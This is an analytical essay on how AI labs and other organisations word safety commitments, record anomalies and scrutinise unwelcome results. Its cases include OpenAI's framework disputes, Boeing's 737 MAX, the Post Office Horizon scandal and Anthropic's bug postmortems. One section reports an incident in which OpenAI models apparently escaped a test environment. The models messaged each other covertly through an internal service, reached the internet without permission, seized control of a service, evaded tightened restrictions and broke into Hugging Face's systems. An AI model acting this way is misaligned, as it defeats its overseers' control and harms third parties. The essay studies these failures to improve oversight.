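An assistant five times worse than claimed would pass the small check more often than not, so a developer whose assistant passes should not announce that the claim has survived a severe test. Repeating the check also makes it more likely that the trigger will be set off by chance. If the developer repeated the 50-run check every month for a year, an assistant with a true rate of 1% would have about a 15% chance of setting off the trigger at least once.

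The claim covers only version 4, on tasks that the developer's own staff wrote, as judged by whatever program looks for missing files. It does not cover later versions, files that the assistant overwrites without deleting, or users who try to provoke a deletion. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so 300 attempts at one task would be little evidence about other tasks. A low rate can also still mean many accidents. At a rate of 0.5%, an assistant that did a million such tasks would delete outside files in 5,000 of them, and the claim would still be true. The developer should publish these limits with the claim, because they will sound like excuses if users first hear them after losing a file.

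### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A lab should word its promises as carefully as its claims about rates. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a table that lists the risks at this level beside the safeguards. The safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against the model working against its developers while the company's staff use it.

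That entry has no further condition. However, the risk column's sentence about models that could get past OpenAI's own monitoring begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a person directing them.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the High rating was enough to require the safeguards, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI held that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy. It had already said so on the day of release in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), writing that it had "recently realized" that the existing wording was "ambiguous". It promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

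OpenAI's reading has some logic: the safeguards address the risk in the neighbouring column, so OpenAI could reasonably require them only of models that pose that risk. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI had already listed a "misalignment" safeguards report as a response to long-range autonomy in any model rated High in any category. If the cybersecurity rule also depended on autonomy, it would add little. When the framework came out in April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, also described cybersecurity in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* as the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind. He said this in passing, but it was before the dispute, when nobody had a model to defend or attack.

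A third reading seems better than either side's. In the framework's section on safeguards, OpenAI lists arguments that a developer could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. On this reading, the requirement did apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI could have met it by showing that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI would then have to produce that evidence, whereas if the rule applied only to autonomous models, it could wait for evidence that the model was autonomous.

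OpenAI was badly placed to do that. In the system card, it acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated network attacks, and US government testers watched the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. OpenAI also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI's compliance therefore depended heavily on how one read the rule.

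According to the same system card, OpenAI had chosen three cybersecurity tests and set a threshold on each. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI treated it as High even though it could not be certain that the model had the abilities in question. For autonomy, OpenAI had set no threshold, and it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The uncertainty was similar in both cases, but OpenAI chose the more convenient answer only where it had not set a threshold in advance. This is only one case, and OpenAI may have found a High rating easier to accept because it also advertises a capable model. Still, the difference is what one would expect if fixed thresholds limit how far a company can reinterpret its results.

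This doesn't prove that OpenAI changed the meaning of its rule to fit the release. Its staff may have intended the narrower meaning all along and worded the rule badly. Drafts or messages from April 2025 could settle the question, but outsiders don't have them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to follow their own published frameworks. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

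No public ruling has settled which reading is right. OpenAI was also slow to make the rewording it had promised. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, still described changes to the framework as something the company would do. OpenAI's separate, undated *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company identifies as its framework under the California law, has no rule tying a High cybersecurity rating to safeguards against misalignment.

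### Whether a model was "Critical"

The next argument was about "Critical", the level above High in OpenAI's framework. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, "of all severity levels", in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if, told only what to achieve, it can plan and carry out a whole cyberattack using "novel strategies" against "hardened targets". OpenAI is then supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

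In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several specialists thought this met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought it did on a plain reading, but he also thought OpenAI could argue otherwise because it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited covered "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

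Johnston's doubt applies only to the first condition. The second is also loosely worded, because OpenAI had not said what makes a strategy "novel" or a target "hardened". OpenAI wrote in its later technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", but it did not assign the research model a capability level.

OpenAI came closer to saying whether the July research model had reached the Critical level when it discussed a different model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out a Critical level for Astra and that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level". Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called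 it "our first model to reach the Critical level". Only the later wording implies that the July research model fell short, because an earlier model could have reached the level without being designated. OpenAI does not appear to have published an assessment showing why the July model fell short.

OpenAI published its reasons for Astra. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to build a web page attack that ran commands on the host computer when the page was opened. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. Examples like these would have been more useful in the 2025 framework. OpenAI could have named several types of system, said how many of them a model had to break into, and listed what help the model could have. People could then have compared the July incident with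 the list. They might still have disagreed about whether it matched, but OpenAI would have had less freedom to decide what the words meant.

The promise to halt was also loose, because OpenAI's framework had no Critical safeguards standard. The company therefore had to write the condition for ending a halt at about the time it might need to halt. In February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. In August, when it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it stopped only the work that did not meet its new security requirements. It also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. By the time it formally rated Astra Critical, it had concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Critics can reasonably say that this was less than a halt, and OpenAI can reply that the rule permits work to continue once the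 safeguards exist.

OpenAI also said in an update on the incident (2026) that it had deactivated the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. For that model, this was in practice at least as strict as a halt. The rating still mattered to outsiders because it would have shown how OpenAI applied the threshold before it had a Critical model that it wanted to release.

### Boeing's promise about the 737 MAX

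A precise promise can still depend on terms that are open to reinterpretation. Boeing said that pilots qualified on the previous 737 would not need simulator training to fly the new 737 MAX. Anyone could check that against the regulator's eventual decision, but the regulator based that decision on a description of the aircraft that Boeing could influence.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced the history in its final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2011 Boeing agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. The more the MAX differed from the older 737, the harder it would be to argue that pilots didn't need simulator training.

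At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees expected "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was a new function. They decided to describe the same software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that the older 737 already had, and to keep calling it MCAS inside the company.

Boeing had evidence that the difference mattered. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this. In 2016 the FAA accepted training without a simulator and allowed Boeing to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. MCAS contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training after all.

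The minutes of the 2013 meeting record staff choosing a classification with its consequences in mind, which is the kind of evidence the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute lacks. But they don't isolate the effect of a public claim. The contract gave Boeing a large financial reason to avoid simulator training, and the committee cites a press release in which Boeing told the public that pilots would not need it, but that release dates from 2014. The case is better evidence that a promised outcome can distort classification than that publicity can.

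Boeing could have reduced this risk by defining "new function" before anyone knew which answer would be cheaper. For instance, it could have counted as new any software that moves a control surface without a pilot's command in conditions where the older aircraft's software would not. Engineers could still have argued that MCAS was safe, but presenting it as an old system would have been much harder. An AI developer faces the same problem with a word like "autonomy". If it promises to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of autonomy, a vague test for that level weakens the promise.

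### What precise claims cost

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule because the rule was fairly specific. Stein-Perlman had complained in 2025 that the framework's sections on safeguards generally left out the level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". Such wording is hard to violate, and a cautious lawyer may advise a company to use more of it. Laws that make frameworks binding strengthen this incentive, since a company that promises more has more to violate.

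A company can limit this exposure fairly easily by amending its plan. Johnston told Nolan that the California law lets a company change its plan as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could have amended the disputed sentence before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics would probably have accused it of weakening a safeguard, but the argument would have been about the policy, not about whether the company had kept its word. A dated amendment also lets outsiders see whether the change came before or after the result that gave the company a reason to make it.

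A threshold can be arbitrary for results close to it. OpenAI had kept an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because its operations were not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the models differed by about three runs in 102, a gap that chance could easily produce. If this test decided the classification, two models of similar consistency fell on opposite sides of the threshold. Near misses therefore call for caution, but a threshold is still worth having, because people who judge each case afresh can also be arbitrary, in ways that are harder to trace.

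The more serious problem is that a published test can narrow what a lab looks for. The imaginary developer of the coding assistant could train version 5 on tidying tasks until it stopped deleting outside files, and never discover that it had begun to overwrite them. CVE-Bench is similarly limited because it covers only flaws in web applications. Fresh tasks help somewhat. When Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material before, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws. It also had experts explore what Astra could do against real systems, without limiting them to a fixed set of questions. A developer should publish the precise claim for the narrow test and keep paying people to search outside it. Their findings may have no agreed threshold, so the developer needs a reliable record of what they saw, made before anyone decides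 what it means.

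## Recording an unexpected result before explaining it

Suppose a user of the imaginary coding assistant complains that it deleted a file outside the folder it was tidying. A support worker who files this as "user chose the wrong folder" has recorded an explanation but left out the details needed to check it, such as the folder the user named and the version of the assistant. If forty support workers do the same, the developer will have a record of forty user errors instead of forty deletions.

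The record has to be quick to make, because people start explaining a surprise almost as soon as they see it. Schunn and Harrison observed three scientists analysing data. The scientists noticed anomalies and gave them more attention than expected results, but they used that attention to propose a hypothesis and elaborate it with other data on the screen.

### How often scientists blame the method

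The psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories at a US university and taped what the scientists said about their results. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 of these meetings, which covered 417 results. Of these results, 223 (53%) were inconsistent with the scientists' predictions.

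The scientists usually went on to the next planned experiment when a result matched the prediction, and looked for a cause when it didn't. For 196 of the 223 unexpected results (88%), they first blamed the method, for instance a wrong incubation temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27.

Interviews suggested that the scientists tended to blame the method at first mainly because they knew how often methods fail, and the follow-up work partly supports them. Of the 154 unexpected results they followed up, 70 did not recur. The other 84 did, and the scientists now explained 51 of them by theory and 33 by method. They therefore ended up explaining about a third of the results they followed up by theory, compared with an eighth of all unexpected results at first. The comparison is rough, because the scientists may have chosen to repeat the results that looked most promising,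 and their later explanations could also be wrong. Still, it suggests that they were too quick to blame the method.

They did not follow up the remaining 69 results. If nobody wrote these down, the next result of the same kind would have seemed to be the first.

These scientists were discussing their own predictions in private, so their behavior gives some idea of how people react to surprises when no public claim is at stake. If an AI lab first blames its tests for nearly nine in ten surprises, that alone isn't evidence of commitment pressure, although the normal rate for software may be quite different. Continuing to blame the test after the result has recurred several times is more suspicious, but the lab may still be right, since a faulty test can repeat the same error.

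Fugelsang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 32 participants judged whether a pill made people happier. Participants first read that the pill's mechanism was plausible, implausible or somewhere in between, and then saw 40 cases one at a time. On a five-point scale, their ratings were about 2 points higher for strong evidence than for weak evidence when the mechanism was plausible, but only 1.3 points higher when it was implausible. This difference was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 cases but not after 40. Participants had been told to treat the 40 cases as one growing body of evidence. Employees of a company usually see one case each, so the evidence can build up only if somebody collects the cases.

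### Seven responses to an anomaly

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The role of anomalous data in knowledge acquisition*, distinguished seven ways in which scientists and science students respond to data that contradict a theory. They also set out the list in a conference paper, *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*. With a public claim in place of the theory, the responses to the deleted file might look like this:

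| Response | What the developer might do |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Close the complaint without giving a reason |
| Reject them | Decide that the program that looks for missing files made a mistake |
| Exclude them | Say that the claim never covered shared folders |
| Hold them in abeyance | Admit that nobody can explain the deletion yet, and keep the claim |
| Reinterpret them | Accept that the file is gone, but conclude that the user's request covered it |
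| Make a peripheral change | Keep the claim and add an exception for one type of file |
| Change the theory | Withdraw the claim |

Chinn and Brewer regard the first six as ways of protecting the theory. The labels only describe what people did, and any of the six responses can be correct if the evidence supports it. For example, the checking program may really have made a mistake.

Someone who rejects a result gives a reason that colleagues can check, unlike someone who ignores it. A log makes a result harder to ignore because the entry stays open until somebody deals with it. It also makes it more acceptable to set a result aside for later, since "unexplained" is often the only honest answer on the first day. The danger is that an entry can stay unexplained for years while the lab's earlier claim remains in print.

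### What an entry needs

The developer's first entry about the deleted file could be short:

> On 3 March at 14:10, version 4 of the assistant was tidying the folder "invoices" when it deleted a file in "contracts". We saved the session. The result affects our claim that the assistant deletes a file outside the assigned folder in fewer than about 1% of such tasks. The assistant may have ignored the limit, a shortcut may have made the two folders look like one, or the checking program may have misread a renamed file. We told the head of testing the same day and have had no reply yet. We will close this entry when we can cause and prevent the deletion by changing one thing. If 300 reruns don't reproduce it, we will mark it unexplained.

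The session matters because it may be impossible to recreate after the next update. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) link the possible causes of an incident to the records investigators would need to test them. These records include logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. In the example, the chain of thought might show whether the assistant had noticed the limit, but testing the shortcut explanation would require a record of what the file tool displayed.

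Staff should log an unexpected result even if it harmed nobody. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, whereas international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated. A company that logged only what these AI laws require it to report would miss many of its early warnings.

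Naming the claim lets someone find related entries. Gomez and colleagues tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents and found that some serious harms were visible only when they assessed many small events together. Their criteria, which draw on EU rules for banks and other financial firms, group events that share a root cause. This works well once investigators know the cause, but on the first day they don't. Grouping by supposed cause would then file the forty deletions separately, each as a different user's carelessness. Investigators know the claim from the start, so it is a better heading for early entries.

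The list of causes should include at least one that would make the claim false. Ezell and colleagues' three categories can help in drawing up the list: how developers built and trained the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in the agent's perception or reasoning. Whoever writes the entry should not single out one cause as the most likely, because an early diagnosis could distort later judgments, as the written estimates did in Falk and Zimmermann's experiment.

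"Told" means that a named person was informed at a recorded time and replied, because a message in a busy channel may not reach anyone who can act on it. The closing condition prevents staff from later deciding that two uneventful weeks were enough proof.

Recording results this way takes time. The biologists discussed about 19 unexpected results per meeting, and an AI company running automated tests around the clock will see far more. The company could save the raw records automatically and ask people for a full entry only when a result bears on a published claim. This is another reason to word claims precisely, because it is hard to tell which results bear on a vague claim.

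Lawyers may also object, because an entry that lists "the claim is false" as a possibility could later appear in court. Aviation investigators address a similar fear with a no-blame principle, but a company can't promise its staff that a court will adopt one. Outsiders will seldom see the entries, but they can ask when the company first saw a problem, when it first offered an explanation and when it closed the matter. A company with a working log should be able to give all three dates without revealing anything confidential.

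### Horizon

Keeping a log is not enough if the people defending the claim never read it. In 1999, the British Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, a computer accounting system supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Engineers recorded many faults in the system, while the Post Office repeatedly assured the public that it was robust.

Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, were held responsible for any gap between Horizon's figures and the cash they had. If Horizon was accurate, the branch must have lost the money through carelessness or theft. Since that would explain the shortfalls, the main anomaly was that so many sub-postmasters insisted they had lost nothing. In Chinn and Brewer's terms, the Post Office reinterpreted the shortfalls and rejected the testimony.

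When two numbers in its accounts differed, the Post Office recorded the difference as a debt, which assumed an explanation that nobody had observed. In March 2019, the High Court in London found that sub-postmasters had no way to dispute a figure on screen in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, so they had to telephone a helpline. Many have since recalled being told that nobody else had the problem. A national count of disputed shortfalls would have shown that this was untrue.

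City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that only 50 to 60 of the roughly 1,000 people prosecuted escaped conviction. The BBC reported that at least 59 people told the later public inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and that ten of them had attempted it.

Fujitsu's support staff had meanwhile kept individual fault tickets and a database of known errors, which the High Court examined in a second judgment, in December 2019. In 2006 one engineer had written that a fault seen at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk had been around for years and affected several branches most weeks. She left her ticket open so that she could check for herself whether the latest fix had worked, which is a very good way to decide when to close an entry. But staff kept the tickets to get software repaired, and much of their content never reached the courts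 trying sub-postmasters. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches. According to the meeting's notes, which the December judgment cites, they worried that if the bug became widely known, branches might lose confidence in Horizon and blame it for future discrepancies. They also worried about court cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing Horizon's data. The notes are unusually direct evidence of pressure to protect a position the Post Office had already taken. However, the staff had read the anomaly correctly, and the pressure was on what to disclose. Fear of losing court cases could explain that pressure without any attachment to the public claim.

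In the December judgment, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the version introduced in 2010 was at first only slightly better. Bugs in both had created false shortfalls many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had publicly denied. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

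The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, has since heard 298 witnesses over 226 days. In the first volume of its final report, it concluded that some employees, including senior ones, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original system could produce illusory losses. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* adds that some employees also knew of errors in the updated system. Nigel Railton, chair of the Post Office (2025), apologised on the day of publication and admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters".

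An employee who knew the truth and said otherwise was concealing it, while one who should have known may have sincerely believed the public claim or never seen the tickets. As the legal blogger obiterj (2025) noted in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry*, the first volume deals mainly with the human impact and compensation, and the inquiry was still drafting the rest when that volume appeared. For now, the case is strong evidence that an organisation can defend a claim for years against its own supplier's records, but weaker evidence that it does so because it made the claim in public.

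### Complaints about Claude

Anthropic's problem in 2025 was much smaller, and the company found and published the causes within weeks. It had also assured users about the cause before it finished investigating.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that on 5 August a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first bug much worse, and complaints rose sharply. At its peak two days later, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

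On 9 September, Anthropic posted the update *Model output quality* (2025) on its public status page. Anthropic described two bugs it had fixed, said it was still investigating, and added that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". It did not mention the third bug, which had affected Claude Opus 4.1, although Anthropic was still watching for problems with that model.

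Anthropic could truthfully give that assurance about its intentions before it knew what was wrong. But many users wanted to know whether the answers had gotten worse, and a lab should log that question separately.

By 17 September, Anthropic was making a broader claim, attributing the problems users had reported to "infrastructure bugs alone". This included any complaints that its engineers could not examine because of privacy controls. The engineers had also reversed one change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the fault there. They had good evidence for three bugs, but they could not have shown that infrastructure bugs caused every reported problem.

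The line between a bug and a deliberate trade-off was also less clear than the assurance implied. One bug was in a shortcut that Anthropic used to choose the next word faster, knowing that it might make small errors among very unlikely words. But the shortcut sometimes dropped the most likely word, which Anthropic had not intended. Anthropic later switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

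An earlier anomaly had involved the same part of the system. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped words. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed the deeper fault in the shortcut, which the workaround had hidden for eight months. If the original entry had required someone to show that the bug did not return with the workaround switched off, they might have found the fault before users did.

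Anthropic gave several reasons for its slow diagnosis. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory, and the company had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its systems. Better records would have helped most with the last two problems. Separate entries for each symptom, with the model, platform and time, could have distinguished the bugs, which a single entry for "Claude seems worse" would have mixed together. For example, one bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, a symptom that is easy to recognise once someone starts counting cases.

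Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and better tools for tracing complaints. But when users complained about Claude Code the following March, neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. In its account, Anthropic wrote that it took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing before staff ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

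Anthropic's public explanation changed as it learned more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Executives then attributed the complaints to changes made to reduce delays and respond to feedback about usage, and said the company had announced these changes in its list of updates. On 23 April it acknowledged three mistakes. In Chinn and Brewer's terms, Anthropic went from rejecting the complaints, to reinterpreting them as side effects of a sensible decision, to accepting them and changing its procedures. Throughout, it maintained that it never intentionally degrades its models. Anthropic disputes that it was not fully open, and told Nolan that it had documented the causes in full.

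The second explanation was partly true, which may have made other causes harder to notice. Anthropic had told users within the product about the lower reasoning default, and when they complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, it made the setting easier to find. From 26 March the deletion bug was also making the model forgetful, and a complaint about either problem could easily have looked like a complaint about the other. Keeping an entry open until somebody had explained each symptom would have helped somewhat, because less reasoning doesn't obviously explain why a model forgets what it has just done.

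It is unclear whether Anthropic's earlier assurance slowed its diagnosis. Tests that failed to reproduce the problem would have misled even a company that had made no promises. The assurance may have made Anthropic more willing to accept "normal variation" as the explanation, but the published accounts can't show that. Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible.

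### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's technical report on how its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 includes a chronology of what its employees saw and did. Staff noticed the early signs and acted on some of them, but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

In May, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, which nobody had intended. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

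The service failed late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that agents had taken control of the service. The responders shut it down that day. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on agents over 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents got round the restrictions again from 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. On 20 July it connected the activity with the intrusion and informed Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

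OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware in early July of the message board or of how significant the agents' communication was. But one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. A single entry under a heading such as "agents under test stay inside their test environment" would have contained the observations from May and June by the time of the second alert. It would also have had a space for the name of whoever could stop the tests, which would have shown whether anyone had been named.

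The 27 June decision looks like reinterpretation. Staff accepted that the activity was real and connected it with a test in which models were supposed to attack things. Suspicious traffic is less surprising during such a test, which may be why they let it continue, though this is a guess. The 5 July response was more like a peripheral change. Staff repaired the weaknesses they had found but still assumed that the environment could contain the agents. A closing condition might have required staff to show, before the tests resumed, that agents could no longer pass messages or reach the internet by any route staff could find. That would have taken longer than two days and might still have missed the route the agents found next.

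Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* described the company as having missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. Warnings do stand out more in hindsight, so judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had handled that month and how many had proved harmless. The gap between the teams and the leaders is harder to excuse, because closing it only required someone to pass the signals on, whether or not they had interpreted them correctly.

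OpenAI wrote this chronology, though outside researchers also investigated. It supports an explanation in which information was not passed on. It does not show that anything OpenAI had said publicly about its models or testing influenced the decisions in May, June or July. Internal documents might show such an influence. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion and that other states had asked it to preserve its records.

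## Checking welcome and unwelcome answers equally

A log entry doesn't show whether a result is real, so an analyst looks for an artefact, such as a bug in the test, a mislabelled file or an instruction that gave the answer away. These checks are legitimate, but an analyst who runs them only when a result contradicts the company's claim can do each one honestly and still reach a biased conclusion.

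### How extra checks explain away a real effect

Suppose the unwelcome result is real. Each check has a 20% chance of turning up a plausible artefact that had nothing to do with the result, and the analyst stops at the first one. With a single check, the analyst wrongly explains the result away 20% of the time. With up to five checks, this rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and with up to ten it rises to 89%, even though the later checks are no less reliable than the first.

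Checks also find real artefacts, so a lab can't solve the problem just by doing fewer. Suppose that when a result really is an artefact, each check has a 60% chance of producing an explanation. How much that explanation is worth then depends on how many checks had already failed to produce one:

| Check that first gives an explanation | Chance of this if the effect is real | Chance of this if it is an artefact | Odds favour |
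|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 60% | An artefact, 3 to 1 |
| Second | 16% | 24% | An artefact, 1.5 to 1 |
| Third | 12.8% | 9.6% | A real effect, 1.3 to 1 |
| Fifth | 8.2% | 1.5% | A real effect, 5.3 to 1 |

If four checks find nothing and the fifth finds an explanation, that is evidence that the effect is real, because four checks in a row would seldom miss a true artefact. The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the checks are independent and equally good. An outsider who hears only that the lab "found the cause" can't tell which row applies, so the lab should also report how many checks found nothing.

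If a bug stops a model from finishing a dangerous task, the lab gets a welcome result and has no particular reason to look for the bug. After a year of this, its files will contain many unwelcome results with explanations attached and many welcome ones that nobody examined. A new employee who read the files with an open mind would conclude that the evidence for the lab's earlier claim was very good.

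### Harsher scrutiny in experiments

Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, gave people a paper strip that supposedly tested their saliva for an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some participants were told that an unchanged strip meant good health, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news waited longer before accepting that the strip had finished, and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the test, and rated it as less accurate.

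Some of this extra checking was reasonable. Most people who feel well are well, so a bad result from an unfamiliar test strip is more likely to be wrong than a good one. The experiment is evidence that people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, but it is weaker evidence that the extra checking is excessive.

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript with the same method but different results. Reviewers rated the method as worse when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. The manuscript also contained an unintended mistake. About 71% of the reviewers who saw unwelcome results noticed it, against 25% of those who saw welcome ones. The exact figures don't mean much, because the study was small and the mistake was accidental. But the mistake was real, so the suspicious reviewers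 were doing their job properly, and the failure was among those who liked the results and missed it.

### Anthropic's survey for Claude Opus 4.6

One threshold in Anthropic's safety framework was whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached this threshold. Automated tests could no longer support that conclusion, because the model had passed most of them. In one test, it made a program run 427 times faster using experimental scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

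Anthropic asked 16 participants whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools would be more likely than not to turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already be such a replacement. Anthropic then contacted only the five who had given the last two answers. It concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become such a replacement within three months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the same result without the original split and rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

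Anthropic had a sensible reason to ask again, because several of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes. For example, some doubted that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help, and some thought it had made them only slightly more productive. However, Anthropic contacted all five, not just those whose answers conflicted. It could also have looked for conflicting answers among the eleven. Across the survey, estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. If the person who answered 700% also thought replacement was unlikely, Anthropic should have asked about that too.

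Anthropic seems to have had less to gain from a favourable count than one might expect. A model over the threshold would have needed a level of security that Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. Anthropic had decided to publish a report of this kind anyway because it was unsure about the threshold. It also described its argument for ruling the threshold out as "more tenuous than for any previous model", and it disclosed the follow-up itself. It doesn't seem to have been trying to hide bad news, but the follow-up was still one-sided.

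### Why a one-sided follow-up can only lower the count

Even perfect conversations with those five people could have left the count too low. Suppose that four of the 16 really believed the model met the threshold, but one of them misread the question and answered no. Of the other 12, two misread it and answered yes. The first count would be five yeses and eleven noes, as in the real survey. Now suppose that every follow-up conversation reveals what the person truly thinks:

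| Whom the lab questions again | Mistakes it corrects | Final number of yeses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 5 |
| The five who said yes | Two mistaken yeses | 3 |
| All 16 | Two mistaken yeses and one mistaken no | 4 |

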